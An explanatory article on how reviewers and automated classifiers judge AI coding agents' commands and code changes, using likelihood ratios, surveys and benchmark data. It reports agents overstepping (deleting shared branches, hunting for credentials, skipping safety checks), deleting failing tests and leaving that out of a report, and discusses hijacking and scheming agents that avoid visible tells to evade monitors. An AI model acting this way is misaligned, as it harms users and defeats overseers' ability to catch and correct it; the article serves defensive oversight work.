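# Do harmful actions by AI agents leave visible tells, and can capable agents hide them?

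## What is a visible tell, and who looks for it?

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task by taking actions, such as running commands, editing files or calling other software. Coding agents, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, often work on a programmer's own machine with much of the programmer's access. They can delete files, send data to other computers and install software, and some of these actions can't be undone. So a reviewer, either a person or an automated check, judges whether an action or a code change is safe, often quickly and often by what the action looks like. A tell is a visible feature of an action that is more common when the action is harmful than when it is harmless. How far a reviewer can rely on tells depends partly on arithmetic and partly on why an agent would do harm.

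### One ordinary session

Anthropic's official guide, *How Claude Code works*, describes how the agent handles a typical request to fix failing tests. (A test here is a small program that checks whether software behaves as it should.) The agent runs the tests, reads the error output, searches for the relevant files, reads them, edits them and runs the tests again. Suppose the fix also needs a package for handling dates, which the project does not yet use, and the agent adds it.

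To run the tests, the agent issues a shell command, a line of text that tells the operating system to do something, such as delete a folder or start a program. Its edits produce a diff, a display of the lines that a code change adds and removes. The date package is a dependency, outside software that a project downloads and uses. Adding a dependency leaves an install command and new lines in the project's manifest, the file that lists its dependencies. Many projects also keep a lock file, which records the exact versions. The transcript is the full record of the session, including its instructions, actions, results and any written reasoning.

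Whether anyone looks at these things before they take effect depends on the settings. Claude Code can show the user a permission prompt, a request that a person approve an action before it runs. It can also pass the action to a second AI model, the classifier, which approves or blocks it. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* sets out the options, and for the session above they come to roughly this:

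| Step | Manual mode | Accept-edits mode | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read project files | No review | No review | No review |
| Edit a project file | Person, before | Person, afterwards, from the diff | Person, afterwards, from the diff |
| Run the tests | Person, before | Person, before | Classifier, before |
| Install a package that the manifest already lists | Person, before | Person, before | Classifier, before; allowed by default |

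Users can add rules that allow particular commands, and a few sensitive files get extra protection. Anthropic began making auto mode the default in August 2026, citing, among other reasons, that users approve 97% of permission prompts (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026).

Codex uses a different rule for which actions to review. It works inside a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits which files the agent can change and whether it can reach the network. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the automated reviewer judges only requests to go beyond those limits, and routine actions inside the sandbox go ahead unreviewed. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, give an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox, so the protection came from its restrictions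 and not from any judgement about the action. The reviewer judged the other 720 and refused seven. In four of those seven cases the agent found a safer way to continue, and in three it stopped to ask the user.

It makes sense to check commands early and diffs late because file edits are easier to reverse. Claude Code saves a copy of each file before changing it, so the user can undo a bad edit, but it has no such copy of a remote database or a live website. A programmer who reads a diff an hour after the edit has usually lost nothing, as long as nobody has run or published the new code. An hour after a deletion command runs, it may be too late to recover what was deleted.

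The diff also doesn't record everything an agent does in a session. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) point out that a command can delete data, and a file read can expose secrets, without leaving a trace in the resulting code. They surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of the 105 who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 64 (61%) also said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The share among the other developers was 67%, and chance could easily explain the difference. These are self-reports from a recruited sample, but they give little support to the idea that developers who review code carefully also review permission prompts carefully.

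### What the reviewer has to go on

The surface of an action is its text, including the name of the program, the options that follow it, the file path, and the lines that a diff adds. Most of the tells that people can list from memory are surface features, which a simple program can easily search for.

Context is everything around an action that changes its meaning. Coding agents routinely send code from the programmer's machine to an online repository, but doing so is a leak if the code is private and the repository is public. The text of the command can be much the same in both cases, so Anthropic now has its classifier check whether the destination is public, private or trusted. The user's request is also context. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an incident from Anthropic's internal log in which a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a project's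 code). The agent listed the branches on the shared server, picked out those that matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them. Deleting old branches is ordinary housekeeping, but this deletion was dangerous because it was irreversible and the user might have meant only the copies on their own machine.

Effects are what an action does once it runs. Anthropic instructs its classifier to judge an action's real-world impact, not just the wording of the command. That is the right aim, but a check made before the action runs can only predict its effects. Observing them requires letting the action run, either for real or in an isolated copy.

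Reasoning text is the working that a model writes out before it acts or answers. Neither of the two automated reviewers reads the agent's private reasoning. The Codex reviewer receives the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, and relevant tool calls with their outputs. Claude Code's classifier receives mainly the user's messages and the agent's actions, without the agent's commentary or the results of earlier actions. Anthropic left out the commentary so that a persuasive but wrong justification could not sway the verdict. When its engineers restored the commentary and results, the classifier did worse on a test set of overeager actions. But without them, if an agent cancels a job by its identification number, the classifier cannot tell whether the agent looked the number up or made it up.

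### A tell as a ratio

Stamp (2022), in *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning*, built a detector for malicious Windows commands on the hypothesis that certain words, or combinations of words, turn up more often in malicious commands than in benign ones. This is the idea of a tell, and medicine has a standard way to put a number on it. The likelihood ratio of a test result, as the clinical guide *Likelihood ratios* defines it, is the probability of that result in a patient who has the disease divided by its probability in a person who does not. For an agent's actions:

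likelihood ratio = P(feature | harmful) / P(feature | harmless)

The vertical bar means "given that the action is". A ratio of 1 means that the feature is equally common in both groups, so it doesn't help the reviewer distinguish them. The further the ratio rises above 1, the stronger the tell. A ratio below 1 means that the feature is a sign that the action is harmless.

In an invented example, an agent runs 100,000 commands, of which 100 are harmful. 60 of the harmful commands delete something outside the project folder, and so do 999 of the 99,900 harmless ones. The probability of such a deletion is therefore 0.60 for a harmful command and 0.01 for a harmless one. The likelihood ratio is 60, which makes the deletion a strong tell.

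Now let a reviewer flag every command that has the feature and nothing else. Three quantities describe the result:

- The miss rate is the share of harmful actions that the reviewer lets through. Here it is 40 out of 100, or 40%.
- The false alarm rate is the share of harmless actions that the reviewer flags or blocks. Here it is 999 out of 99,900, or 1%.
- The base rate is how common harmful actions are among all the actions reviewed. Here it is 100 out of 100,000, or 0.1%.

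The reviewer raises 1,059 flags, and 60 of them are correct, so a flagged command is harmful only about 6% of the time, despite the strong tell. Bayes' theorem gives the same answer. The odds that a command is harmful are 1 to 999 before the reviewer looks, and multiplying them by the likelihood ratio of 60 gives 60 to 999. If harmful commands were ten times as common and the tell were the same, 600 of 1,590 flags would be correct, or about 38%.

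People tend to look at the low false alarm rate and forget the base rate. In 2000, the computer scientist Stefan Axelsson described how this mistake, the base-rate fallacy, applies to computer intrusion detection, and Stamp repeats his medical example. If a disease affects one person in 10,000 and a test wrongly flags 1% of healthy people, someone who tests positive has only about a 1 in 100 chance of being ill.

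In a trial, Stamp's own detector caught all 83 malicious commands, some of which came from its training data. On a live stream of commands from many client machines, it produced far more false alarms than he had expected, which he traced to the base rate. He advised against letting any such detector raise alerts without further filtering. According to *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022), most machine-learning detectors of the time still had false alarm rates of around 1 in 100, the same as in the invented example.

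It is hard to say how low the base rate of harmful actions is for coding agents. Seven of OpenAI's 10,000 actions were refused, which suggests that the rate is low, but a refused action was not necessarily harmful, and the reviewer never looked at most of the others.

### Three sources of harmful action

Conveniently, the likelihood ratio does not depend on how common the disease is, a point the medical literature stresses. But it still varies with which cases make up the "harmful" group, and an agent can come to do harm in quite different ways.

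The most familiar is a mistake or overeagerness. The agent misjudges what an action will affect, or it understands the goal but goes further than the user would approve. Anthropic gives several examples besides the deleted branches. One agent met a login error and began searching configuration files for other credentials. Another saw a safety check fail before a software release and tried again with an option that skips the check. The agents hid nothing in these cases, and anyone reading the command could see the option that skipped the check.

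An agent may also be working for somebody else without its user knowing. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US standards institute NIST, describes agent hijacking as placing malicious instructions in data that the agent is likely to read, such as an email, a file or a website. The attack works because current agents take in trusted instructions and untrusted data as one combined input. Attackers may well want the resulting action to go unnoticed, and they adapt their methods. When NIST's staff and the UK AI Security Institute designed new attacks against one 2024 model, the success rate rose from 11% for the best existing attack to 81%. These rates measure how often the agent obeyed, not whether a reviewer would have noticed, but the increase is a reason to distrust any rate measured only on old attacks.

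Finally, a model may pursue an aim of its own. On its Alignment Science blog, Anthropic uses the term agentic misalignment for a model that pursues its own motivation against a user's instructions, and its examples include altering records and hiding a code change. Harm that a model does on purpose, against the wishes of the people it works for, is sabotage. The US government draws a similar line: NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) treats attacks through hostile data separately from uncompromised models that pursue misaligned objectives. (It also lists models in which someone has deliberately planted a backdoor. There the aim is a person's, though the reviewer's problem is much the same.)

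Some real incidents are hard to classify. In September 2026, Anthropic discussed cybersecurity tests in which the instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected Claude to the open internet. Actions that would have been harmless in the simulation could therefore reach real systems. Anthropic has arranged for METR, an outside evaluation group, to investigate.

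The distinction matters because a tell measured on one source of harm may not work on another. A model with a harmful aim has a reason to disguise its actions if it can foresee what the reviewer will flag, while an agent that oversteps out of zeal has none. If the 100 harmful commands in the invented counts came instead from a model that avoids the feature, and only one of them contained it, the ratio, previously 60, would be 1, and the miss rate would rise from 40% to 99%. The false alarm rate would stay at 1%, so a reviewer who watched only the alerts would see little change.

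Anthropic tuned its classifier to catch overeager behaviour and honest mistakes because it had real examples of those. When it introduced auto mode, it reported that it was not seeing misaligned models in practice. Trębacz and colleagues caution that Auto-review does not protect against scheming, in which a model strategically hides its intent, because such a model's request may look benign. A model with a reason to hide harmful actions may still be unable to do so, and some kinds of damage may be hard to conceal.

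Because there are few natural cases to study, researchers use sabotage evaluations, in which they give a model a harmful goal and see whether it succeeds and whether anyone notices. These evaluations measure capability (what a model can do when told to try), not propensity (what it tends to do unprompted). A model can score high on them and still very rarely attempt sabotage unprompted.

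## Which features make a shell command look dangerous?

Even a short shell command gives a reviewer several things to judge. In `rm -rf dist/`, the program `rm` deletes files, `-r` extends the deletion to everything inside a folder, `-f` turns off requests for confirmation, and `dist/` is the target. Many reviewers take in only part of this. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 survey respondents who answered questions about permission prompts, 47.7% said they read prompts carefully and 33.6% said they skim them. Some concentrate on one element, with 31.8% checking the file that the request names and 25.2% looking at the command or title.

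People who skim commands rely on features that stand out. The table lists eight features that developers or published rules treat as warnings, each with a harmless command that shares it.

| Feature | Harm it may point to | Harmless command that shares it |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting or overwriting | Permanent loss of data | `rm -rf dist/` clears a folder of build output, which the next build recreates |
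| Broad scope | Damage well beyond the task | `grep -rn "TODO" src/` goes through every file in a folder but changes none |
| Raised privileges | Changes to the whole machine | `sudo apt update` refreshes a Linux machine's list of available software |
| Reading credential files | Theft of passwords and access keys | `cat .env.example` prints a template that contains no real keys |
| Sending data to an unknown address | A leak of code or personal data | `rsync -a site/ backup-host:site/` copies a website to its owner's backup machine |
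| Running downloaded code | A stranger's program runs with the user's access | `pip install -r requirements.txt` installs the packages that a project lists |
| Changes that outlast the session | Lasting access for an intruder | `git config --global user.name "Ana"` sets the name on future code changes |
| Text that is hard to read | An effect that the reviewer cannot predict | `find . -type d -exec chmod 0755 {} \;` gives a project's folders their usual permissions |

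Deletion makes developers cautious even when it is routine. In the survey, 69.2% of respondents were less willing to let an agent delete files than to grant other requests, and 23.4% would never allow it. One interviewee had seen an agent ask to delete a computer's entire C drive. Anthropic's current rules for auto mode are narrower. They allow file operations in the project folder by default but block the irreversible destruction of files that existed before the session. Seeing `rm` in a command isn't enough to tell whether it breaks that rule, because that depends on when the files appeared and whether they can be recovered.

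Experts disagree about how broad a deletion can be before it counts as dangerous. *CARE* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which describes a checker for agents' shell commands, labels as harmless a test command that deletes every file ending in `.tmp` from `/tmp`, the system's folder for temporary files. Anthropic's rules block deletions by wildcard (a pattern that matches many names) in that folder and other shared ones. The safety criteria in *SCOUT* (2026), a study of agents that operate a computer's screen and keyboard, also list an overly broad deletion in `/tmp` as an example of an unsafe action. A reviewer's measured error rate therefore depends partly on who labelled the commands.

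Sources also disagree about `sudo`, which runs a command with an administrator's rights. In the survey, 56.1% of respondents said they would never grant it, yet much ordinary maintenance requires it. The criteria in *SCOUT* allow an agent to type the administrator's password when the job calls for it, but not to raise its privileges without cause. Liu and colleagues classed `sudo` as always dangerous and left it out of their pool of harmless commands that look dangerous. That pool therefore can't be used to measure how often a checker would wrongly stop legitimate maintenance commands that use `sudo`.

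Reading a file changes nothing, which may be why 98.1% of the respondents were more comfortable with read-only access. But an agent that has read a file of access keys can send them elsewhere. Developers do see the danger when a question mentions sensitive data, since 61.7% would never give an agent access to it. The command `cat ~/.aws/credentials` looks dangerous only to someone who knows that Amazon's cloud tools keep their keys there. Liu and colleagues' checker gives a low score to reading an ordinary system file and a high one to any access to a file that holds secrets.

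Anthropic's classifier treats sending data anywhere outside the project folder and its configured online repositories as a possible leak until the user lists the destination as trusted. This initially includes a company's own servers. Anthropic warns that repeated refusals for one destination usually mean the classifier lacks context.

When a command downloads code and runs it, the reviewer sees the code's address but not the code itself. *V³AST-Bench* (2026), a set of safety tests for coding agents, lists passing a download straight to the shell as an example of risky behaviour, and Anthropic blocks this pattern by default. However, the official installer for the Rust programming language works this way. The benchmark also gives examples of changes that stay in effect after the session ends, including a new key for remote login, a scheduled job and a script that the version-control program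 Git runs automatically. An intruder would want any of these, but scheduled jobs also have ordinary uses, such as nightly backups.

Hard-to-read text is a different kind of warning because it doesn't point to a particular harm. Salerno and colleagues' interviewees were wary of unfamiliar commands and wildcards. Automated rules can also stop a command because its effect is uncertain. For example, Anthropic blocks a forced folder deletion if the command gives the target as a variable whose value its classifier can't find in the conversation. The agent can clear the block by writing out the exact path.

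### The approval game

A browser game offers some evidence about which of these features people notice. scalex.dev's *Suffering from Agent Permission Fatigue?* introduced it: the player has 60 seconds to approve or deny commands from an imaginary coding agent. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* gives the results from over 40,000 plays and 409,000 decisions. That is about ten decisions per play, of which three or four concerned harmful commands. The average player missed a third of the harmful ones, but the rate varied a good deal by type:

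| Type of harmful command | Examples | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Obviously destructive | Deleting everything on the machine | 11.7% |
| Persistent changes | Planting a scheduled job, tampering with Git's settings | 23.8% |
| Data theft or code execution | Sending data to an unknown service, installing a package with an imitation name | 33.4% |
| Reading out-of-scope files | `cat ~/.aws/credentials` | 35.0% |

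Players missed commands that read credentials three times as often as obviously destructive ones. The game didn't test why, but a plausible reason is that the wording of a command to delete the whole machine shows both the damage and the target, while a command that prints a key file looks like any other file read.

Players also blocked many harmless commands. They blocked `rm -rf dist/`, which deletes a build folder, 45% of the time. They blocked a command that freed a network port by stopping the program using it 43% of the time, and one that pointed npm, the JavaScript package manager, at a company's internal server 59% of the time. Players denied obviously destructive commands 88.3% of the time, only about twice as often as the build folder deletion. By that comparison, a refusal is weak evidence that a command is destructive, with a likelihood ratio of about 2. Many players seem to have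 reacted to `rm -rf` without giving much weight to what came after it.

Some of the best scores for catching threats came from players who simply refused a lot of commands. Of all players, 35.2% caught every harmful command they saw, but only 20.8% did so while blocking no more than one in five of the safe ones. Another 7% of players approved everything. Miss rates fell over the first few commands and rose again towards the end of a play, possibly because players were tired or rushing to beat the clock.

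The overall miss rate is weak evidence about ordinary work, and the game's author acknowledges that it was not an academic study. The players chose to take part, many of them presumably after seeing the game on the programmers' forum Hacker News, and the figures count plays, not people. A few players sent invented scores directly to the game's server. The time limit probably made players miss more threats, but about 34% of the commands were harmful and players knew to expect threats, which probably made them miss fewer. When Anthropic put one dangerous prompt in front of each of 1,053 paid testers during a coding session, most approved it. The ranking of the four types is more believable than the rates, because the same players judged every type under the same time limit. Even so, the game had only 37 harmful commands, so the ranking could change with different examples.

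### What the published rules look for

Companies that automate the review have had to write down what counts as dangerous. In its engineering post on auto mode, Anthropic described more than twenty rules for blocking actions, in four groups:

- Destroying or leaking data, for example by overwriting a repository's history, deleting cloud storage in bulk or sending internal data outside the company.
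- Weakening security, for example by turning off logs, installing a login key or scheduled job, or changing the agent's own permissions.
- Crossing trust boundaries, for example by running code from an outside repository, searching stores of credentials for a usable key or sending data to a service that the user never named.
- Bypassing review or affecting other people, for example by releasing software to customers or altering shared resources.

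OpenAI's list for its Codex reviewer is much the same. Trębacz and colleagues name data theft, exposed secrets, deletion, weakened security settings and untrusted code, and they add obeying instructions from untrusted content that conflict with the user's. Most of the features in the first table appear on both lists. Raised privileges and unreadable text are less prominent, perhaps because they are signs of possible harm rather than harms themselves.

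Both companies also let the user's wishes override some warnings. The Codex reviewer approves nominally risky actions that the user has explicitly asked for. Anthropic separates soft rules, which the user can override by describing the exact action, from hard rules, which no request can override. The built-in hard rule covers data theft. Under a soft rule, "force-push this branch" (overwrite the shared copy of it) authorises that action, but "clean up the repo" does not. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the dangerous operation but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it, an error that a better list of command features would not fix.

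The rules also change. The engineering post gave pushing code directly to a project's main branch as an example of bypassing review. According to Anthropic's current documentation, such pushes are allowed by default in the repository where the agent is working, though the classifier still checks their contents.

Microsoft's code editor, VS Code, uses a simpler system that matches command names. By default, according to Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions*, common read-only commands run automatically, while `rm` and its Windows counterpart `del` need approval. Such rules are fast and predictable, but a rule about `rm` doesn't distinguish deleting a build folder from deleting a home directory. Microsoft calls the system a best-effort convenience, not a security boundary, and recommends restricting what commands can reach where the risk is high.

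### How much the features reveal

Liu and colleagues measured how much different kinds of evidence contribute. Their checker gives each command a score based on the type of command, the files it targets, any match with known attack patterns, and the structure of the text, such as nested commands. If the score passes a threshold, the checker blocks the command or refers it to an AI model. They tested it on 220 dangerous commands, most of them from public collections of attack techniques, and 329 safe ones. They then removed one kind of evidence at a time, using a version without the AI model:

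| Evidence used | Dangerous commands caught | Safe commands flagged |
|---|---|---|
| All four kinds | 75.9% | 1.8% |
| Without the type of command | 42.3% | 1.8% |
| Without the target files | 52.7% | 1.5% |
| Without known attack patterns | 60.9% | 0.3% |
| Without the structure of the text | 73.2% | 1.8% |

Most of the information came from what a command does and where it does it, with little from odd-looking text. The scoring exaggerates this contrast somewhat because it gave the structure of the text only a third of the weight of each other kind of evidence. Still, the result suggests that any players of the game who reacted to `rm -rf` but overlooked the folder name were missing useful information.

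Liu and colleagues also ran other reviewers on the same commands. A list of 22 keyword patterns flagged no safe commands but caught only 17.3% of the dangerous ones. Granite Guardian, an IBM model designed to screen text for unsafe content, not shell commands, caught 82.3% but also flagged 45.9% of the safe ones, so it was only 1.8 times as likely to flag a dangerous command as a safe one. The full checker, which uses the AI model for borderline cases, caught 75.9% and flagged 0.9% of the safe ones, a ratio of about 83.

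Even that ratio leaves many false alarms when dangerous commands are rare. Liu and colleagues consider a case where 100 of 10,000 commands are dangerous. The checker would stop about 76 of them and miss 24. It would also wrongly block about 90 safe commands, so more than half of its alarms would be false.

The real figure could be much higher. The false alarm rate rose to between 8% and 13% on fresh samples of safe commands, drawn from a pool in which nearly a third contained suspicious-looking words. At those rates, the checker would wrongly block roughly 800 to 1,300 of the same 10,000 commands. It also did worse on AI-written commands. The researchers prompted a coding model to carry out attacks and collected 600 of its commands. Without the AI judge, the checker blocked 54% of them. With the judge, it blocked 39%, because the judge sometimes approved commands that the fixed rules had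 flagged.

Companies were looking for malicious commands on their own machines long before coding agents existed, and checking the wording of those commands has worked fairly well. *Democratizing ML for Enterprise Security* (Momeni, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system at Google that processes up to 250 billion log events a day. One of its detectors looks for reverse shells, commands that give someone at another computer control of the machine. A deliberately loose word filter passes about 70,000 events a day to a trained model, which selects about five. After the system merges duplicates, a human analyst receives roughly one case every two days.

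The researchers were surprised that simple models, which count short sequences of words, did as well as neural models designed to capture a command's meaning. They suggest that the simple models more easily pick out a short telltale string inside a long command. This is good evidence that human attackers, who mostly reuse known techniques, leave tells in their commands. It is weaker evidence about agents, whose harmful commands may come from overeagerness and so resemble normal work.

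Google's detectors also have to deal with harmless look-alikes. Hydra, for example, is the name of both a password-cracking tool and a framework for configuring Python programs. Two commands may use the same program to contact another machine, one to hand over control and the other just to check that a connection is possible. Analysts' verdicts helped the model to tell such cases apart. On a year of Google's commands, a model that the team retrained daily on those verdicts found 53 real cases with 30 false alarms, against 43 and 107 for a model that they left unchanged. Some of what separates harmful from harmless commands is evidently local knowledge about what is normal in one organisation. (Neither count includes attacks that both models missed.)

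### When the text does not settle what runs

The same command can be harmful or harmless. *SENTINEL* (2026), a study of attacks that use Windows' own tools, gives the example of `ntdsutil snapshot`, which copies a network's database of user accounts. An administrator may run it to prepare for a disaster, and an intruder may run it to harvest passwords. To tell the two apart, a reviewer has to ask who is running the command and why. Developers already do some of this with agents. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 63.6% looked more closely at requests they did not expect, and 67.3% were less willing to grant requests that did not fit the task.

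Whether a command is dangerous can also depend on what is stored on the machine. The most divisive command in the game, approved by 45.9% of players, was `cat ~/.zshrc`, which prints a settings file for the user's shell. Some developers keep access keys in that file, so printing it exposes secrets, but others objected on Hacker News that theirs holds nothing sensitive.

Other commands are just names for commands defined elsewhere. When someone types `npm run analyze`, npm looks up "analyze" in the project's `package.json` file and runs the command it finds there. In most projects, this is a routine tool that reports the size of the software, but it could be anything in another project or after someone edits the file. The person approving the command sees the same three words each time. Many other build tools work similarly, because programmers find it convenient to type a short name instead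 of a long command.

scalex.dev reports that players approved `npm run analyze` 64.7% of the time, the highest miss rate of the game's 37 harmful commands, even though the suspicious definition appeared just above the prompt. The miss rate across the three commands of this kind was 52.5%, compared with 28.4% for the other commands that stole data. Players often missed the danger even when they were shown the relevant context, at least when they had a minute to play and the command had a familiar name.

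Standing permissions have the same weakness, because the user approves a command by name in advance. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of users inside OpenAI had allowed every command that starts with `python`, although nobody can tell from that word what program will run. Anthropic suspends permissions this broad while auto mode is on, including blanket permissions for package managers' run commands, so that those commands go to the classifier. If the agent runs a script it has written, the classifier is instructed to judge the script's contents rather than the short command that starts it.

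## What do reviewers look for in a code change?

Someone reviewing a code change usually has more time, and more to read, than someone answering a permission prompt. Besides the diff, the reviewer often has the author's description, a list of the automated tests that passed and the request that started the work. Many projects bundle these into a pull request, a proposal to merge changes into the project's main code. A pull request contains one or more commits, which are saved sets of changes, each with a short message.

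*Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) includes an illustrative session with several warning signs. The user asks the agent to fix a bug in the part of a program that reads dates and not to touch anything else. The agent fixes the bug, but it also reformats the whole file, renames three internal functions, deletes two failing tests elsewhere with the message "remove flaky tests", and changes the settings of the automated checks that the whole team uses. It then reports that all tests pass, which is true because it deleted the failing ones. In its report, it mentions the tidying and the new settings but not the deleted tests.

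Someone who read only the agent's report would miss the deletion. Someone who read only the diff would see it, but might not know that the user had ruled it out. Most of the features that reviewers look for in a diff similarly depend on something outside it:

| Feature of the change | Why it worries reviewers | What the diff alone does not settle |
|---|---|---|
| Large size | Problems are easier to miss among many lines | How large the change needed to be |
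| Files outside the task | The agent may have gone beyond the request | What the user asked for |
| Changes to login, encryption or deployment code | A small mistake can expose every user | Whether another part of the system guards against it |
| Removed tests or checks | A fault may remain with nothing left to reveal it | Whether the test was wrong or out of date |
| Embedded secrets | Anyone who can read the code can use the password or key | Whether the key is real and still works |
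| Unexplained complexity | The reviewer can't be sure what the code does | Whether simpler code would do the job |
| A description that does not match | Reviewers use the description to decide where to look | Whether the author was careless, unfinished or dishonest |

### How much the features tell a reviewer

Reviewers react to the size of a change, which is the easiest feature to measure. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites research in which maintainers merged larger agent-written pull requests less often. In *Security in the Age of AI Teammates*, Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied 1,293 agent-written pull requests that dealt with security. Rejection was more strongly associated with complexity and wordiness than with explicit mention of a security topic. Busy maintainers may turn down a long, tangled change because it takes more work to check, so these findings don't necessarily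 mean that reviewers suspected harm.

Risky patterns in deployment files are too common to be much use alone. Sakib, Banik and Jadliwala, in *Trust but Verify?*, had two AI models search 4,022 agent-written pull requests for risky patterns in sensitive kinds of file, such as deployment settings and scripts. The models flagged 38.9% of the pull requests, and 53.6% of those with at least 1,000 lines. For files that control automated checks or build Docker containers (packaged software environments), the flag rate was 87.6%. If nearly all of the changes to these files were harmless, the likelihood ratio of a flag could not exceed about 1.1, even if every harmful change were flagged. Most of the flagged patterns were lapses such as failing to fix the exact version of an outside tool.

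Removed tests and features are more informative, though not as a sign of who wrote the change. According to *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026), pull requests with detectable agent involvement more often add tests, while human-authored ones more often modify or delete existing tests. But an agent may delete something to make an error go away. *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026) measured this with 25 pull requests that contained planted defects. Three Claude models each tried five times to repair each pull request, using an automated checker that reported which of the project's rules the code broke. Fable removed the feature instead of repairing it in 17 of 125 runs when the checker did not look for deletions and in none when it did, although a few pull requests account for most of the difference. Sonnet removed the feature in 29 runs without the deletion check. Programs can easily detect deletions,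 so this is one of the easier tells to act on.

Sakib and colleagues examined 272 apparent secrets, such as passwords and access keys, in agents' pull requests and found that only 74 were genuine. Humans had introduced about two-thirds of those. This fits with *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026), which compared agents' and humans' work across 37,623 pull requests. It found that agents' code was less likely to contain a risky security pattern (an odds ratio of 0.63), partly because it had fewer embedded credentials. Reviewers and security tools raised a warning about only 14 of the 74 genuine secrets in Sakib and colleagues' study. Sakib and colleagues count the other 60 as missed but label them "silently removed" in one chart, so somebody may have noticed some of them without commenting.

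Mismatched descriptions seem to be uncommon. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Gong, Pinna et al., 2026) scored 23,247 pull requests on how well the description fitted the change. The score accounts for the description's length, the file types it mentions and the kind of task. It rated 406 descriptions (1.7%) a poor match. The true share could be higher, since the score found only 55% of the mismatches that human annotators had marked in a test sample, though about a quarter of the mismatches it reported there were wrong.

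When the researchers sorted 432 partly or wholly mismatched descriptions by hand, the most common problem (45.4%) was claiming changes that were not in the diff. Another 22.0% left out significant changes. Omissions are more worrying for a reviewer who uses the description as a guide, because nothing in it would lead them to look for the missing changes.

Maintainers accepted 28.3% of the pull requests with poorly matched descriptions and 80.0% of the others. This gap is weaker evidence that reviewers notice a mismatch than it appears, because more than half of the mismatched group came from a single agent, GitHub Copilot, and maintainers accepted only 3.4% of those. Without Copilot, the paper's counts give acceptance rates of roughly 62% and 82%. Some of the mismatched pull requests may also have been unfinished drafts. Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to check that the diff isn't empty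 and to look for placeholder text such as "I'm starting to work on it".

### What developers say they check

The survey by Wu and colleagues gives the fullest account of how developers review agents' code. Over five weeks in August and September 2026, the researchers recruited developers through social media and referrals, mainly on LinkedIn, and through Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in studies. They received 583 submissions and kept 203. They removed 122 for reasons such as failed attention checks and duplicate answers, 251 for finishing in under 13 minutes, and seven more after manual review. The time limit may have excluded some honest but quick respondents. Nearly two-thirds of those who gave a country lived in the United States, and half of the sample used coding agents every day.

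When reviewing an agent's code, 63% of respondents said they compare it with the requirements, 56% said they inspect diffs, and 53% said they try to understand the approach behind the change. Fewer rely on automated tests (38%), another developer (21%) or another AI tool (12%). When a pull request contains a lot of AI-written code, 57% pay more attention to whether the change is unnecessarily large or complex, and only 7% review it in roughly the same way as any other.

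Many of them also doubt that this is enough. About 55% find it hard to review changes that are large or span several files, and 51% find it hard to spot problems in code that looks plausible. About 69% agreed that line-by-line review can't keep up with the amount of code that agents produce. Half said they sometimes approve code they don't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long.

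As the first section described, respondents who read code carefully did not reliably review agents' actions with the same care. Across the sample, the share who often approved an action without close review ranged from 21% for reading sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or other connected services. Respondents who inspected diffs were less likely to approve four of the seven types of action without close review, including destructive commands and access to secrets. But among respondents who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not.

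All of these figures are self-reported, and people may remember their habits as better than they are. Approving a familiar, low-risk action without close review can also be reasonable.

In a second survey, *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) asked 239 practitioners in 31 countries what makes an AI-written pull request worth reviewing. Few of the features they listed were about the code itself. Respondents wanted a limited scope, a reason grounded in the project, evidence of testing beyond the automated checks, someone to answer questions and someone to maintain the code after it is merged. AI authorship alone was not a reason to reject a change. A stated reason and a limited scope would also help a reviewer judge a suspicious change, because they make it easier to see what doesn't belong.

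### How much review agents' changes receive

Public records from GitHub, the main site for sharing code, show less review than the surveys might suggest. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 agent-written pull requests in projects with at least 100 stars (a rough measure of popularity). About 61% had no recorded review, another 23% had reviews only from AI agents, and the remaining 16% had a review involving a person.

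It would be easy to conclude that people wave agents' work through, but the comparison with human work points elsewhere. In projects that had both kinds of pull request, a person took part in reviewing about 30% of the agents' and 31% of the humans'. The low overall figure therefore probably reflects which projects the agents' changes went to. What differed was the kind of involvement. In those same projects, about a quarter of people's comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI agent, such as a request to fix an error, compared with under 2% on human ones. (Someone may also read a change and merge it without leaving any record.)

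Even when a person comments, the comments may have little visible effect. For *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026), Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues inspected by hand 717 agent-written pull requests that had some human involvement, from projects with at least 500 stars. Of the 364 that maintainers merged, 79.1% showed neither a revision in response to feedback nor a correction by the reviewer. Of the 353 that they rejected, 35.7% had clearly failed in some way, 31.2% were rejected for workflow reasons such as duplication, and 33.1% had no visible reason for rejection. Because so many decisions are unexplained, it is hard to learn from these records which features of a diff lead reviewers to reject it.

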